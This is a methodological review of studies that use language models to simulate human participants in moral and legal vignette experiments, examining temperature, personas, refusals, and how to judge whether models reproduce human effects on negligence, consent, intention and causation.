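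Even within one condition, an earlier answer can affect a later one. In the chairman experiment, each model first rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved and then judged whether he had acted intentionally, in the same order as the human participants. Keeping the first answer in view copies the human procedure, but it may also make the second answer more consistent with the first. The software by Liu and colleagues lets a researcher ask a question without keeping it in the context for later questions, which suits a side question that should not affect the rest of the study. If the human participants could remember their first answer, the model should normally have it in view too.

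### The role and the form of the answer

A persona specifies whose judgment the model should predict, and using different personas adds variation between sessions. Arbel's description of Mary Alvarez includes her ethnicity, political leaning, temperament and an IQ of 102. A group of such characters can resemble a national sample, at least on paper, but the model may answer from a stereotype of an older Hispanic woman with a high-school education. The plain "artificial intelligence" message used by Almeida and colleagues avoids this risk and elicits the model's default answers, but sessions given the same story then differ only by chance.

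Almeida and colleagues also told the models to reply with a number and added, "DON'T explain your reasoning." Numbers are easy to compare with human ratings, and a number without an explanation is closer to the quick judgment that most vignette studies ask people to make. In the hidden-fee experiment, Arbel instead let the models write freely, because earlier research suggested this can improve their reasoning. Another model and a set of fixed rules then extracted the scores, and a manual check of several answers found few errors.

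The main problem with free text is probably not extraction errors but that an explanation written before the rating can change the rating, because a model generates each word from the words before it. If the model starts by setting out the law on negligence, its score may follow the law more closely than its immediate answer would have. Free text is therefore better for studying considered judgments, and numbers for quick ones. This distinction is less clear for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply, even if the reply is only a number.

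### Temperature

Language models can give different answers to the same question because they choose each token partly at random. Temperature controls how much chance enters into this choice. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the score of token i, p_i is the probability of choosing it, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all possible tokens.

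If the odds of "yes" over "no" are 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they rise to 81 to 1 at 0.5 and fall to 3 to 1 at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the model almost always gives its most likely answer. A very low temperature makes a study easier to repeat, but it hides how close the model was to answering differently. A high temperature reveals more of the alternatives but produces more garbled replies.

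Almeida and colleagues wanted more variation, so they tried a few values and settled on 0.95 for Gemini Pro, 0.85 for Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat, and 1.2 for GPT-4. These values are not directly comparable because GPT-4's scale ran from 0 to 2 and the others' from 0 to 1, and early tests suggested that the same setting affected the models differently.

The higher temperature settings produced little variety in the chairman experiment. In every valid answer, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 called the harm intentional and the help unintentional. The formula shows how this can happen. If the odds of "yes" are 999 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they are still about 316 to 1 at 1.2, so fifty sessions would have about an 85% chance of all giving the same answer. More sessions would measure this one model's answer more precisely but would reveal little about how people differ.

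Raising the model's temperature until its answers varied as much as people's would mean little. People disagree for reasons such as experience and values, while the model's answers would differ only by chance.

#### Fixing the settings in advance

Choosing settings by trial can also exaggerate a model's match with the human data, because some of the agreement may result from trying many settings and reporting the closest one. This is less of a worry for Almeida and colleagues, who were looking for variation rather than a better match.

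In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much such choices can matter. Cummins tried to simulate 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires, using 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, demographic detail, and way of presenting the questions. Some combinations ranked the participants well but reproduced the spread of their answers poorly, and others did the reverse. Cummins then used 66 other combinations to repeat part of an earlier study of simulated survey respondents. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from .23 to .84, although a researcher could have defended any of the settings.

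The study used attitude questionnaires and did not measure how ratings shift between two versions of a story. Such shifts may be less sensitive to the settings, because a tendency to give high ratings affects both versions and cancels out when the researcher subtracts one rating from the other. The range is still wide enough that researchers should fix the model, prompt, temperature and scoring rules before seeing any results, or report results for several reasonable combinations.

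### Counting refusals and invalid answers

Some replies cannot be used as they are. A model may refuse, write an essay when asked for a number, or give a 3 when the only options are 0 and 1. Almeida and colleagues used text-processing rules to recover answers from wordy replies and discarded the rest. In one study, some models gave ratings on a scale of 10 to 70 instead of 1 to 7. The researchers converted these ratings back, which saved data but required a guess about what the ratings meant.

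The losses varied greatly between models and studies. In the hindsight experiment with one ending per session, 99 of GPT-4's 100 runs were usable, compared with 77 for Claude 2.1, 54 for Llama 2 Chat and 28 for Gemini Pro. In a study of when deception is permissible, Llama 2 Chat never followed the required format. Gemini Pro's losses in a questionnaire on moral values included 11 requests that failed with a content error, even though the researchers had switched off its filter for harmful content.

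Having few valid answers makes a result less precise. The problem is more serious if answers go missing more often in one condition than in another, because the remaining answers may then misrepresent the difference between the two. Claude 2.1 gave no valid answers to the stories about sexual consent, so the researchers dropped it from most of that analysis. Its average would otherwise have covered only medical treatment and police searches.

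The chairman experiment also lost answers unevenly, with all 13 discarded replies coming from the harm version and 12 of those from Claude 2.1. If Claude read the harm version in 50 of its 100 runs, it gave 38 valid answers, all calling the harm intentional. Even if its 12 discarded replies had all said "not intentional", 76% would still have called the harm intentional, while none called the help intentional. The missing answers could have exaggerated the effect, but they could not have created it.

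This check is possible only if researchers report the losses for each condition. They should also keep the original replies, so that others can apply different scoring rules. The software by Liu and colleagues records the settings, the model's full input, its full reply and the score taken from that reply.

### The negligence experiment from start to finish

In Arbel's repetition of Jaeger's negligence experiment, seven models each played 99 personas, the same number as Jaeger's participants, and judged all four of Jaeger's stories as each persona. Arbel then ran everything again without personas, which made 7 × 99 × 4 × 2 = 5,544 planned answers. Each reply had to be in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read. After a strict check, 5,529 answers remained. Only 15 were missing, so refusals could hardly have affected the result.

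Because the four stories cover every combination of common practice and cost, the same answers can show the two effects separately. Let R be the average negligence rating for a story, with 90 or 10 for the percentage of people who take the precaution, and W or N for whether it is worth its cost. Then

effect of common practice = [R(90,W) + R(90,N)] / 2 − [R(10,W) + R(10,N)] / 2,

effect of cost = [R(90,W) + R(10,W)] / 2 − [R(90,N) + R(10,N)] / 2.

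Half of the stories in each average used to measure the effect of common practice involve a worthwhile precaution, so cost cannot produce that effect. Likewise, common practice cannot produce the effect of cost. The table gives both effects in points on the 21-point scale, for models playing personas.

| Respondents | Effect of common practice | Effect of cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger's participants | 4.98 | 1.11 (not significant) | 4.5 to 1 |
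| Average of the seven models | 9.71 | 4.41 (significant) | 2.2 to 1 |
| Mistral Medium | 7.42 | 1.69 | 4.4 to 1 |

On average, the models ranked the two considerations in the same order as people did. All seven rated the person as significantly more negligent when the precaution was common. This is some evidence that the models were not simply repeating textbooks. But they reacted almost twice as strongly as people to common practice and about four times as strongly to cost. Both of the models' average effects lie above the 95% confidence intervals for people.

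Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception to the pattern. Its effect of common practice, 6.23 points, was within the human range, but its effect of cost was among the largest of any model, so common practice did not dominate its judgments as it did people's. A researcher who looked only at the effect of common practice would have counted Gemini among the most human-like models.

Mistral Medium came closest to people on the two effects together. Its reaction to cost was within the human range, but its reaction to common practice was still too strong. Arbel identified it as the best of seven models only after seeing the results, so some of its lead may be luck. Grok-4-Fast came closest in the consent experiment.

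The earlier version of the article reported quite different numbers for the same stories. It used 12 models and 117 personas, let the models answer in free text, and had another model convert the text into scores. Common practice again made the ratings harsher, but by only 2.6 points in the model closest to people. Cost had no significant effect in most cases. These models reacted too weakly to common practice, whereas those in the later version reacted too strongly. Because the models, personas and answer format all changed, the comparison cannot show which change caused the difference, but it does suggest that the direction of the effect is more dependable than its size.

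#### Why cost affected the models

The cost effect may arise because the models learned from legal and economic writing that it is reasonable to expect a cheap, useful precaution. If so, they are combining lay judgment with some doctrine. The effect was even larger without personas, which fits this explanation. But doctrine cannot fully explain the models' judgments, because a model that strictly applied the Hand formula would have reacted more to cost than to common practice.

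Alternatively, people may care about cost, but Jaeger's sample was too small to show it. The width of the confidence interval implies that an experiment with 99 people would detect a true effect of 1.11 points only about a third of the time. The models might have learned a real feature of human judgment that the human experiment missed.

Even if the true human effect of cost is 1.11 points, the models' effect of 4.41 points still needs explaining. The models may exaggerate every effect. They roughly doubled the effect of common practice, and if they also doubled the effect of cost, the true human effect would be about 2.3 points. That is inside Jaeger's confidence interval, and it would make the ratio between the two human effects about 2.2 to 1, the same as the models'. But even with 99 people, an effect of 2.3 points would have had roughly an 85% chance of reaching significance, so Jaeger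 would have been somewhat unlucky to miss it.

Repeating Jaeger's experiment would help decide between these explanations. It would need about 350 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1.11 points. If the human effect were close to zero, exaggeration could not explain the models' reaction to cost, and doctrine would be a more likely source. If it were around 2 points, the models would have the right balance between cost and common practice but react too strongly to both.

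## Judging whether the human pattern has been reproduced

In the negligence experiment, the models on average ranked common practice above cost, as people did, but they reacted more strongly to both than people did. They reproduced the human result if matching the order is enough, but not if they also have to match the strength of each effect.

### Five standards

A model's answers can match people's in five ways:

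- *Direction:* the average answer moves the same way when the researcher changes the story.
- *Ordering:* if a study measures several effects, the ones that are larger in people are also larger in the model.
- *Size:* the average answer moves about as far as people's does.
- *Average level:* the average answer to each version is close to people's.
- *Spread:* the answers vary about as much as people's do.

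Let H1 and H2 be people's average ratings of two versions of a story, and M1 and M2 the model's. The model matches people in direction if M2 − M1 has the same sign as H2 − H1, in size if the two differences are about equal, and in level if M1 is close to H1 and M2 is close to H2. A model that rates every story two points lower than people do matches them exactly in size but not in level.

If a model's averages match people's exactly in both conditions, the difference between conditions also matches in size and direction. A near match guarantees neither. Suppose people average 4.0 in the first condition and 4.5 in the second, while a model averages 4.4 and 4.1. Each of the model's averages is within 0.4 points of the human one, but the model's average falls between conditions when it should rise.

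Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found a similar problem in real data. They had three small models predict how 59,508 people in 62 countries answered questions about climate change, some of them after reading one of 11 messages. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points out of 100, hardly worse than two simple statistical formulas, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of how much the messages changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the formulas. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated (a correlation of .10). Choosing the prompt that best predicted individual answers made the estimates of the messages' effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. Although the study wasn't about moral judgment, it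 gives a good reason to test separately how well a model predicts people's answers and how well it predicts changes in them.

Matching the direction of a human effect is the easiest standard to meet. A model whose answers shifted for some irrelevant reason would still have an even chance of shifting the right way. It would also have an even chance of putting two effects in the right order, but only a 1 in 24 chance of doing so with four.

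### Arbel's consent experiment

Arbel's repetition of one of Sommers's experiments meets some of these standards and clearly fails others. In the experiment, Steve buys a toy from a salesperson who lies to him either about what the toy is (the essential lie) or about the reward points he wants (the material lie). Eight models each played the 202 personas, for a planned total of 1,616 judgments. The models rated from 1 to 7 how much the lie mattered to Steve and how far he had consented.

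| Average rating | Essential lie | Material lie | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, people | 5.46 | 6.31 | 0.85 |
| Importance, models | 5.00 | 6.41 | 1.40 |
| Consent, people | 3.68 | 4.72 | 1.04 |
| Consent, models | 2.08 | 2.42 | 0.35 |

The models' ratings shifted in the same direction as people's. They rated the lie about the points as mattering more to Steve but as leaving more of his consent intact. The 95% confidence intervals for these differences are 1.27 to 1.53 points for importance and 0.19 to 0.50 for consent, so chance is a poor explanation for either shift. Seven of the eight models shifted in the same direction as people on consent.

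The models did not reproduce the size or order of the human shifts. Their consent ratings shifted a third as much as people's, and their importance ratings about 1.6 times as much. People's consent ratings therefore moved slightly more than their importance ratings, while the models' consent ratings moved much less than their importance ratings. The human order may not be reliable, though, because the two human shifts are close in size.

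The size of the human shift in consent ratings is uncertain. About 100 people read each version, and if their ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the shift would run from about 0.5 to 1.6 points. The true gap between people and models could therefore be much smaller than the one in the table.

The difference in level is harder to dismiss. The models' consent ratings were 1.6 points below people's after the essential lie and 2.3 points below after the material lie. After the material lie, people's average was above the midpoint of 4, while the models' was far below it. A judge who used the models to learn what ordinary people think about that lie would get the wrong answer, even though the models passed the test of direction.

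The models' low ratings may also explain their small shift. They averaged 2.42 after the material lie, so to match the human shift they would have had to average 1.38 after the essential lie. That would have required most of their answers to be 1, the lowest possible rating.

#### Whether safety training lowered the ratings

Arbel suggests that the companies' later training, meant to keep models within strong ethical boundaries, may have made the models reluctant to find consent. He calls this speculative and says his design cannot identify the cause. Testing this would require comparing models before and after that training, and he used only finished models.

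Later in the article he labels the low ratings "safety alignment" with less hesitation. He argues that personas corrected another distortion but not the low ratings. Without personas, about 73% of the importance ratings for the material lie were 7, the highest possible, and personas cut this to about 42%. Consent ratings stayed low either way. This suggests that the two distortions have different causes, but it doesn't suggest that safety training is one of them.

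A model that had absorbed the canonical view, on which any fraud defeats consent, would also give low ratings to both versions. Safety training does not always lower consent ratings. In an earlier experiment by Almeida and colleagues, GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, gave higher consent ratings than people did. But those stories involved decisions made hastily or without the capacity to decide, rather than lies, so Arbel could still be right about deception or about newer models.

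#### Comparing individual models

To compare individual models, Arbel combines their errors on the two shifts into a distance:

d = √[(model's consent shift − 1.04)² + (model's importance shift − 0.85)²].

Grok-4-Fast came closest to people, with a distance of about 0.65. DeepSeek R1 scored 2.04 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.27, mainly because they greatly exaggerated the difference in importance. A model that ignored the lie and gave both versions the same ratings would score 1.34, closer to people than DeepSeek R1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the ratings of both shifted in the right direction on both questions. The distance is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has learned the human pattern. It also ignores the level of the ratings, so Grok-4-Fast could score well and still rate consent far lower than people do.

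### Eight experiments on the models of 2023

Almeida and colleagues repeated eight experiments on GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat. Their results are out of date as a description of what models can do, but they still show how the standards can lead to different conclusions.

For seven of the experiments, the researchers calculated the correlation between people's average answers and each model's across all the conditions. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of averages form a rising straight line when plotted against each other, not that they are equal. If people's averages for three stories are 3, 4 and 5 and a model's are 1, 4 and 7, the correlation is 1 even though the differences between stories are three times as large for the model.

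| Experiment | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | .96 | .82 | – | – |
| Moral foundations | .82 | .57 | .85 | .60 |
| Rule violation | .92 | .62 | .65 | .59 |
| Hindsight, one ending per session | .84 | .44 | .75 | .71 |
| Hindsight, both endings | .96 | .95 | .86 | .82 |
| Consent | .58 | .13 | – | .39 |
| Causation | .68 | .24 | −.01 | .40 |

A dash means the model gave too few valid answers. The remaining experiment, on side effects, had only two conditions, which is too few for a useful correlation. The .60 for Llama 2 on moral foundations is doubtful because the paper's text implies a value of at least .82.

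#### Deception and broken rules

Neele Engelmann, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier asked people when it is acceptable to deceive someone. In one of her three scenarios, a dying woman asks a doctor about her son, who has died in an accident. The doctor wants to lie, either because he is too busy to comfort her or because she has less than an hour to live and he wants her to die peacefully. In another version, a woman recovering from a heart attack would die of shock if she learned that her son had broken his leg, so her sister wants to hide it from her. Participants chose whether the deception was forbidden, permissible or obligatory, and for each version most gave the answer Engelmann expected.

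GPT-4 and Gemini Pro followed the same broad pattern, but Gemini Pro disagreed seriously with people on one scenario despite its correlation of .82. Most people rejected the deception in the forbidden version of that scenario, averaging 0.35 when "forbidden" was scored as 0 and "permissible" as 1. Gemini Pro averaged 0.89, close to permitting it. GPT-4 was less likely than people to call a deception obligatory.

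In another experiment, 127 students in an introductory law course in Ireland rated whether someone in a story had broken a rule. The stories differed in whether the person had violated the rule's wording, its purpose, or both, and in whether the purpose was morally good or bad. Violating a good purpose raised the students' ratings by 2.02 points, while violating a bad one raised them by 0.35, which was not statistically significant. Violating a good purpose also raised all four models' ratings more than violating a bad one did.

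GPT-4's answers had the highest correlation with the students'. However, the students' opinions about whether the person had done something bad accounted statistically for the extra weight they gave to good purposes, and the same was true of Gemini Pro but not of GPT-4 or Claude 2.1. A model's average answers can therefore be close to people's even when the two depend on different considerations.

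#### How a correlation can mislead

The hindsight experiment, in which a risk turns out either badly or harmlessly, produced some of the highest correlations when each session included both endings. Gemini Pro's correlation was .95, yet the ending didn't significantly affect its answers to any of the six questions. People's answers to all six differed between the two endings, although most of the differences were small.

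The correlation is probably strong because the questions used different scales. At least one asked for a percentage, and others used a scale from 1 to 7. A model that answers about 50 to the percentage question and about 4 to the rest will give answers that correlate strongly with people's, whether or not the ending affects them. Gemini Pro gave only 27 valid sets of answers, so the ending may have had a small effect on its answers that the test missed, but the correlation is not evidence of one.

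The causation experiment shows the opposite problem. In one story, a boss orders Suzy to arrive at nine and Billy to stay away. Both arrive at nine and a motion detector goes off. If it takes two people to set off the detector, readers agree more strongly that Billy caused it to go off when he disobeyed an order than when he was free to come. If one person is enough, the effect reverses.

Thomas Icard and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, attribute this reversal to the alternatives people imagine. When Billy breaks a rule, readers think about what would have happened if he had obeyed. The alarm would not have gone off if it needed two people, but Suzy would have set it off anyway if it needed only one.

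When the alarm needed two people, all four models gave Billy a larger causal role if he broke the rule, though the difference was uncertain for Claude 2.1. When one person was enough, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave him a smaller role for breaking the rule, as people do, but GPT-4 and Gemini Pro gave him a larger one. GPT-4 may have treated a rule-breaker as more of a cause in every case, which would be a cruder pattern than the human one.

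Yet GPT-4 had the highest correlation with people in this experiment (.68), while Claude 2.1's was near zero (−.01). A researcher who relied on the correlations would have picked the model that failed the most informative test. Claude's success is also uncertain, because its shift in the condition where one person was enough could have been due to chance.

#### Consent without careful thought

The clearest failure was an experiment on consent by Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Roseanna Sommers. In it, someone agrees to a medical procedure, to sex or to a police search of their home. The person either thinks the decision through, could do so but doesn't bother, or is incapable of doing so. People gave average consent ratings of 5.98 to the careful person, 6.38 to the careless one and 4.78 to the incapable one. Academic writers usually hold that consent must be autonomous, which might lead one to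 expect a lower rating for the careless person than for the careful one.

GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 all gave lower consent ratings to the careless person than to the careful one. People surprisingly leaned the other way, though the difference was weak and not quite significant when Almeida and colleagues reanalysed the data (p = .052). The models still match people poorly, because their ratings were clearly lower for the careless person, whereas people did not think that carelessness reduced consent.

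Average ratings also varied widely. Across all versions, people's consent ratings averaged 5.70 out of 7, GPT-4's 6.18 and Llama 2's 2.22. Llama 2 still ranked the three subjects in the same order as people, with sex highest and the police search lowest. GPT-4 came much closer to people's average but ranked the police search highest.

Even these averages may not mean the same thing for people and models. The consent score averages the answers to three questions. Those answers were fairly consistent with one another for people (a reliability of .74, where 1 is perfect), but less so for GPT-4 (.63), Gemini Pro (.53) and Llama 2 (.23). Llama 2's three answers had so little in common that averaging them makes little sense.

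#### Moral values

The moral foundations experiment used a questionnaire on how relevant considerations such as care, fairness, loyalty and purity are to right and wrong. It did not vary a story between groups, so it can test only whether the models match the level, ordering and spread of human answers. All four models gave loyalty less weight than people did, and all but Llama 2 clearly did the same for purity.

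Llama 2 differed significantly from people on only 4 of the 15 items, compared with 7 for GPT-4 and 11 for Claude 2.1. But Llama 2 gave only 23 valid sets of answers, against GPT-4's 100, which made real differences harder to detect, so its lower count doesn't show that it was the most human-like. Showing that a model matches people requires evidence that any difference is small, which takes more data than failing to find a difference.

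### Exaggerated effects and missing disagreement

Almeida and colleagues conclude that models tend to exaggerate effects found in people, partly because their answers vary less. This is partly a result of how psychologists measure effects. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation s of the answers:

d = (M2 − M1) / s.

If the answers vary half as much, d doubles even though the averages have not moved.

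In the hindsight experiment with one ending per session, the largest human effect size was 0.83, while those for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. The models' answers also varied less, with an average standard deviation of 0.88, compared with 1.62 for people's. With the same difference in averages, this smaller spread would raise an effect size of 0.83 to about 1.5. It could explain the smallest of the models' effects, but the largest must also reflect bigger differences between the averages. Reporting the difference in averages and the spread separately would show how much each contributes.

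The chairman experiment is the extreme case. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 answered unanimously in each condition, so the gap between the harm and help conditions was 100 percentage points, compared with 59 in Knobe's sample and 83 in the German survey.

Llama 2's side-effect effect seems to have been weaker than people's, although Almeida and colleagues write that all the models heightened the effect. On a measure where 0 means no association between the story and the answer and 1 means a perfect one, Llama 2 scored .39, while Knobe's original percentages imply a score of about .59.

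#### Why one answer cannot stand for a population

A model that always gives the most common human answer can get the direction right and still be a bad substitute for a group of people. If 82% of people call the chairman's harm intentional, about 91% of randomly drawn groups of twelve would include at least one person who disagrees. Twelve sessions with the GPT-4 of 2023 would all have given the same answer every time, so a researcher could not have used them to find out that people disagree or to study who does.

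The same problem can affect an average that looks right. In the causation experiment, GPT-4 answered 4 on a seven-point scale to every story in which nobody broke a rule. People's answers to those stories had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so many people clearly agreed or disagreed that the character was the cause. Opposing views can average out near the middle, but GPT-4's identical answers show no such disagreement.

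Almeida and colleagues, following earlier work on GPT-3, call this uniformity the "correct answer" effect. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 also described themselves as politically moderate every time they gave a valid answer. But in the experiment on broken rules, the models' answers varied almost as much as people's, with a standard deviation averaging 1.36, compared with 1.58 for people. The spread of answers in the consent experiment can't be judged, because the paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 13 points, which are impossible on a seven-point scale.

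To match human disagreement, a model's answers would have to differ in the same proportions as people's and, ideally, for similar reasons. More variation does not necessarily make a model more human-like. Gemini Pro's answers on moral foundations varied more than people's (1.59 against 1.23), but its averages correlated with theirs at only .57, and some of the variation was probably noise.

Models don't always exaggerate human effects either, so no single correction can convert the size of a model's effect into a human one. In the negligence experiment, the models' reaction to common practice was 9.71 points, about twice the human figure of 4.98, so halving it would nearly match the human result. But in the consent experiment the models shifted by only 0.35, compared with 1.04 for humans, and halving that shift would widen the gap.

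### Results from newer models

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 12 classic experiments, including Knobe's. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, which are smaller versions of their companies' systems. The study scored whether the models' and people's responses support the same conclusion about an effect, and separately whether the effects are the same size.

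For the conclusion, let p be the probability that an effect is real according to the human data, and q the same probability according to the model's data. In its simplest form, the score is

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

Most of the human effects were nearly certain, so p was close to 1 and the score was close to q. A high score therefore means that the model clearly showed the effect too. The average score was about .40, and the highest was .53, from Gemini 3 Flash role-playing people with the original participants' characteristics. Models tended either to reproduce an effect closely or to miss it almost completely, which the average doesn't show.

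The score for size multiplies the correlation between human and model effects by a penalty for model effects that are too large, too small or too uniform. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored .265. Liu and colleagues estimate that a perfect repetition with new human participants would score about .93, since even human results vary by chance. The models' main problem was the ordering of the effects. Some models were about right on overall scale, but no model's effects correlated with people's at more than .31.

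This seems to contradict Arbel, who concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. But he compared two influences on the same kind of judgment, while Liu and colleagues compared effects from unrelated experiments, some of them on number estimates and games played for money. A model might correctly predict that people care more about common practice than about cost, but not whether the side-effect effect is larger than a bias in estimating numbers.

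Combining models did not solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues chose one of the ten models at random for each answer, the score for conclusions fell to between .27 and .37. Mixing models made the answers more varied, but they did not vary in the way people's answers do.

Their main results combine Knobe's experiment with three others from social psychology, so they do not show how well the newer models did on the chairman stories. Raimondi and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2025, when their fine-tuned models showed the side-effect effect across 80 scenarios. In the human data they used for comparison, the average intention rating was 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones, so people did not simply judge the bad ones intentional and the good ones unintentional.

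Researchers have also tested newer models on causal judgment. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems in which either of two independent causes can produce an effect. Suppose rain or a sprinkler could have made the grass wet. Once you know the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass. The students hardly made this adjustment, while most models made a much larger one. The students also tended to treat one cause as a sign of the other even when they didn't know whether the effect had occurred, a mistake most models avoided.

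Nevertheless, some models' answers had a rank correlation of about .85 with the students' answers. These models agreed with people about which outcomes were more likely overall, but did not make people's characteristic mistakes. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025), an earlier test that included models from the GPT-5 family, found that 24 of 30 models made a larger adjustment than people did.

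Neither study tested judgments about whether breaking a rule makes someone more of a cause, so neither shows whether newer models would repeat GPT-4's mistake about the motion detector. As of early October 2026, there were no known replications of these moral and legal experiments on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

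## Checking whether the model answers as a layperson or as a lawyer

A model trained on both everyday arguments and legal writing could learn to judge either as a layperson or as a lawyer, depending on the prompt. Its answers to a single prompt would then show only which way of judging that prompt brings out. To find out whether a model has learned both, researchers have to ask it to judge the same stories in different roles and measure how much its answers change.

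Arbel compared the models' answers as ordinary Americans with their default answers, but had no separate condition in which they answered as lawyers.

### Negligence and consent with and without personas

In the negligence experiment, the role changed how much weight the models gave to cost. The table shows both effects in points on the 21-point scale.

| Respondents | Effect of common practice | Effect of cost | Ratio |
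|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger's participants | 4.98 | 1.11 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Models without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 | 1.3 to 1 |

Without personas, common practice still mattered more than cost, but only slightly. The models' default answers were therefore closer to the textbooks than the answers they gave as invented laypeople. But they did not follow the Hand formula, which would have made cost matter more than common practice. The default answers look like a mixture of the lay and textbook patterns.

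The personas seem to have changed which facts influenced the models' ratings, though Arbel cannot rule out that they only added random noise. Noise would usually pull average ratings towards the middle of the scale, which would shrink the effects of both cost and common practice. But the effect of cost fell by 2.34 points while the effect of common practice rose by 1.21, so noise alone is a poor explanation.

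Personas brought the models closer to people on cost, where their average error fell from 5.64 to 3.30 points. But their average error on common practice, which they already exaggerated, rose from 3.52 to 4.72. With personas, Gemini 2.5 Pro came much closer to people, while the results for DeepSeek R1 were mixed. Mistral Medium matched people most closely when the models played personas, and it was about as close without them. Its result without personas is better evidence of its default judgment than its score in the role of a layperson.

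Either the details of a persona or the instruction to answer as someone else could have caused the shift. A researcher could narrow down the cause by also giving the models equally detailed personas of lawyers. If the models have learned both patterns, we should find that

C(lawyer) > C(layperson),

where C is the effect of cost on the negligence ratings in each role. If any long description of a person reduces the effect of cost, the two values should be about equal. The researcher would also need to put the stories to real lawyers, who may not judge the way their textbooks recommend.

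In the consent experiment, the role given to the models hardly affected the direction of the results. Seven of the eight models attributed more consent after the material lie than after the essential lie, both with and without personas. The one exception was GPT-5 Chat in one condition and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the other. These results can't show whether the models were answering as laypeople or as lawyers, because laypeople's judgments and the old legal distinction between kinds of fraud put the two lies in the same order.

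Personas mainly made the models less likely to give the material lie the top importance rating of 7. Arbel attributes the models' heavy use of 7 by default to an "expert mode" in which they think in categories. But people rated this lie 6.31 on average, so if they answered in whole numbers, at least 31% of them chose 7 too. A high rating doesn't indicate legal expertise, since laypeople and lawyers would both say that the lie mattered a great deal to Steve. Giving fewer 7s helps the models match human averages, but it doesn't show that they have replaced a lawyer's judgment with a layperson's.

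The role also affected which model came closest to people. Grok-4-Fast came closest with personas and GPT-5 Chat came closest without them, so researchers cannot assume that the best model in one role will be the best in another.

### Hidden fees and two groups of people

Of the three experiments, only the hidden-fee one has answers from both laypeople and legally trained people, so it allows a direct comparison. Arbel's main text and a footnote differ on whether the legally trained group came from Harvard and Yale or were clerks in California courts. The footnote also lists 423 participants in his own study, 43 of them lawyers, while the main text mentions 127 simulated ones.

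*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*, by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, describes its comparison as between lay and "legally trained" respondents. A 2019 draft of the article gives more detail. The lay group was 57 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The legally trained group was 57 people recruited at alumni reunions of the Harvard and Yale law schools, of whom 61% were still students and 86% came from Harvard. The draft includes no court clerks in this comparison. It agrees with Arbel's main text and not with his footnote, though the sample may have changed before publication.

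Both groups rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with three statements about William, the car buyer who discovers the hidden fee.

| Statement | Laypeople | Legally trained people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court would probably require William to pay | 5.65 | 4.35 | 1.30 |
| William consented to the fees | 4.77 | 3.51 | 1.26 |
| It is fair to require William to pay | 3.26 | 2.79 | 0.47 |

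The legally trained people were divided about the law, with about half (51%) expecting a court to make William pay, compared with 84% of laypeople. Their average therefore shows what a group from two elite schools believed but does not establish the correct legal answer.

#### What the models' answers had in common with each group

All eight of Arbel's models rated enforcement highest, then consent, then fairness. He presents this as a success in reproducing lay judgment, although both human groups ranked the three the same way.

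He also found that 23 of the models' 24 average ratings (three per model) were within one standard deviation of the lay average. This test is even easier to pass, because laypeople disagreed so much that their standard deviations were about 2 points. All three averages of the legally trained group are also within that distance of the lay averages.

Only the distance to each group can separate them. For each model, Arbel calculated

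d = √[(E − E_h)² + (C − C_h)² + (F − F_h)²],

where E, C and F are the model's average ratings for enforcement, consent and fairness, and the letters with an h are the averages of one human group. By the draft's figures, the two groups are 1.87 points apart on this measure. Five of the eight models were nearer to laypeople, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were nearer to the legally trained group. If each model had an even chance of falling on either side, five or more would be nearer to laypeople 36% of the time (p = 0.36). The count is no evidence that models in general sound like laypeople.

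The measure also has a weakness because it weights fairness as heavily as the other two ratings, even though the human groups did not differ significantly on fairness. Suppose a model rates consent exactly as laypeople do, rates enforcement halfway between the two groups, and rates fairness 1. It is 2.35 points from laypeople and 2.28 from the legally trained group, so it is classed as answering like a lawyer only because it rates the fee as very unfair. This may have happened to some of the three models, since the models as a whole rated the fee significantly less fair than laypeople did.

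The separate ratings are more informative than the distance. On consent, the models' average was about midway between those of laypeople and legally trained people. On enforcement, it did not differ significantly from the lay average and was, if anything, slightly higher. Laypeople differ most from legally trained people, and from the law itself, on enforcement, so the models' high enforcement ratings are the best sign in this experiment that they had picked up a lay belief, although the models were answering in the role of laypeople.

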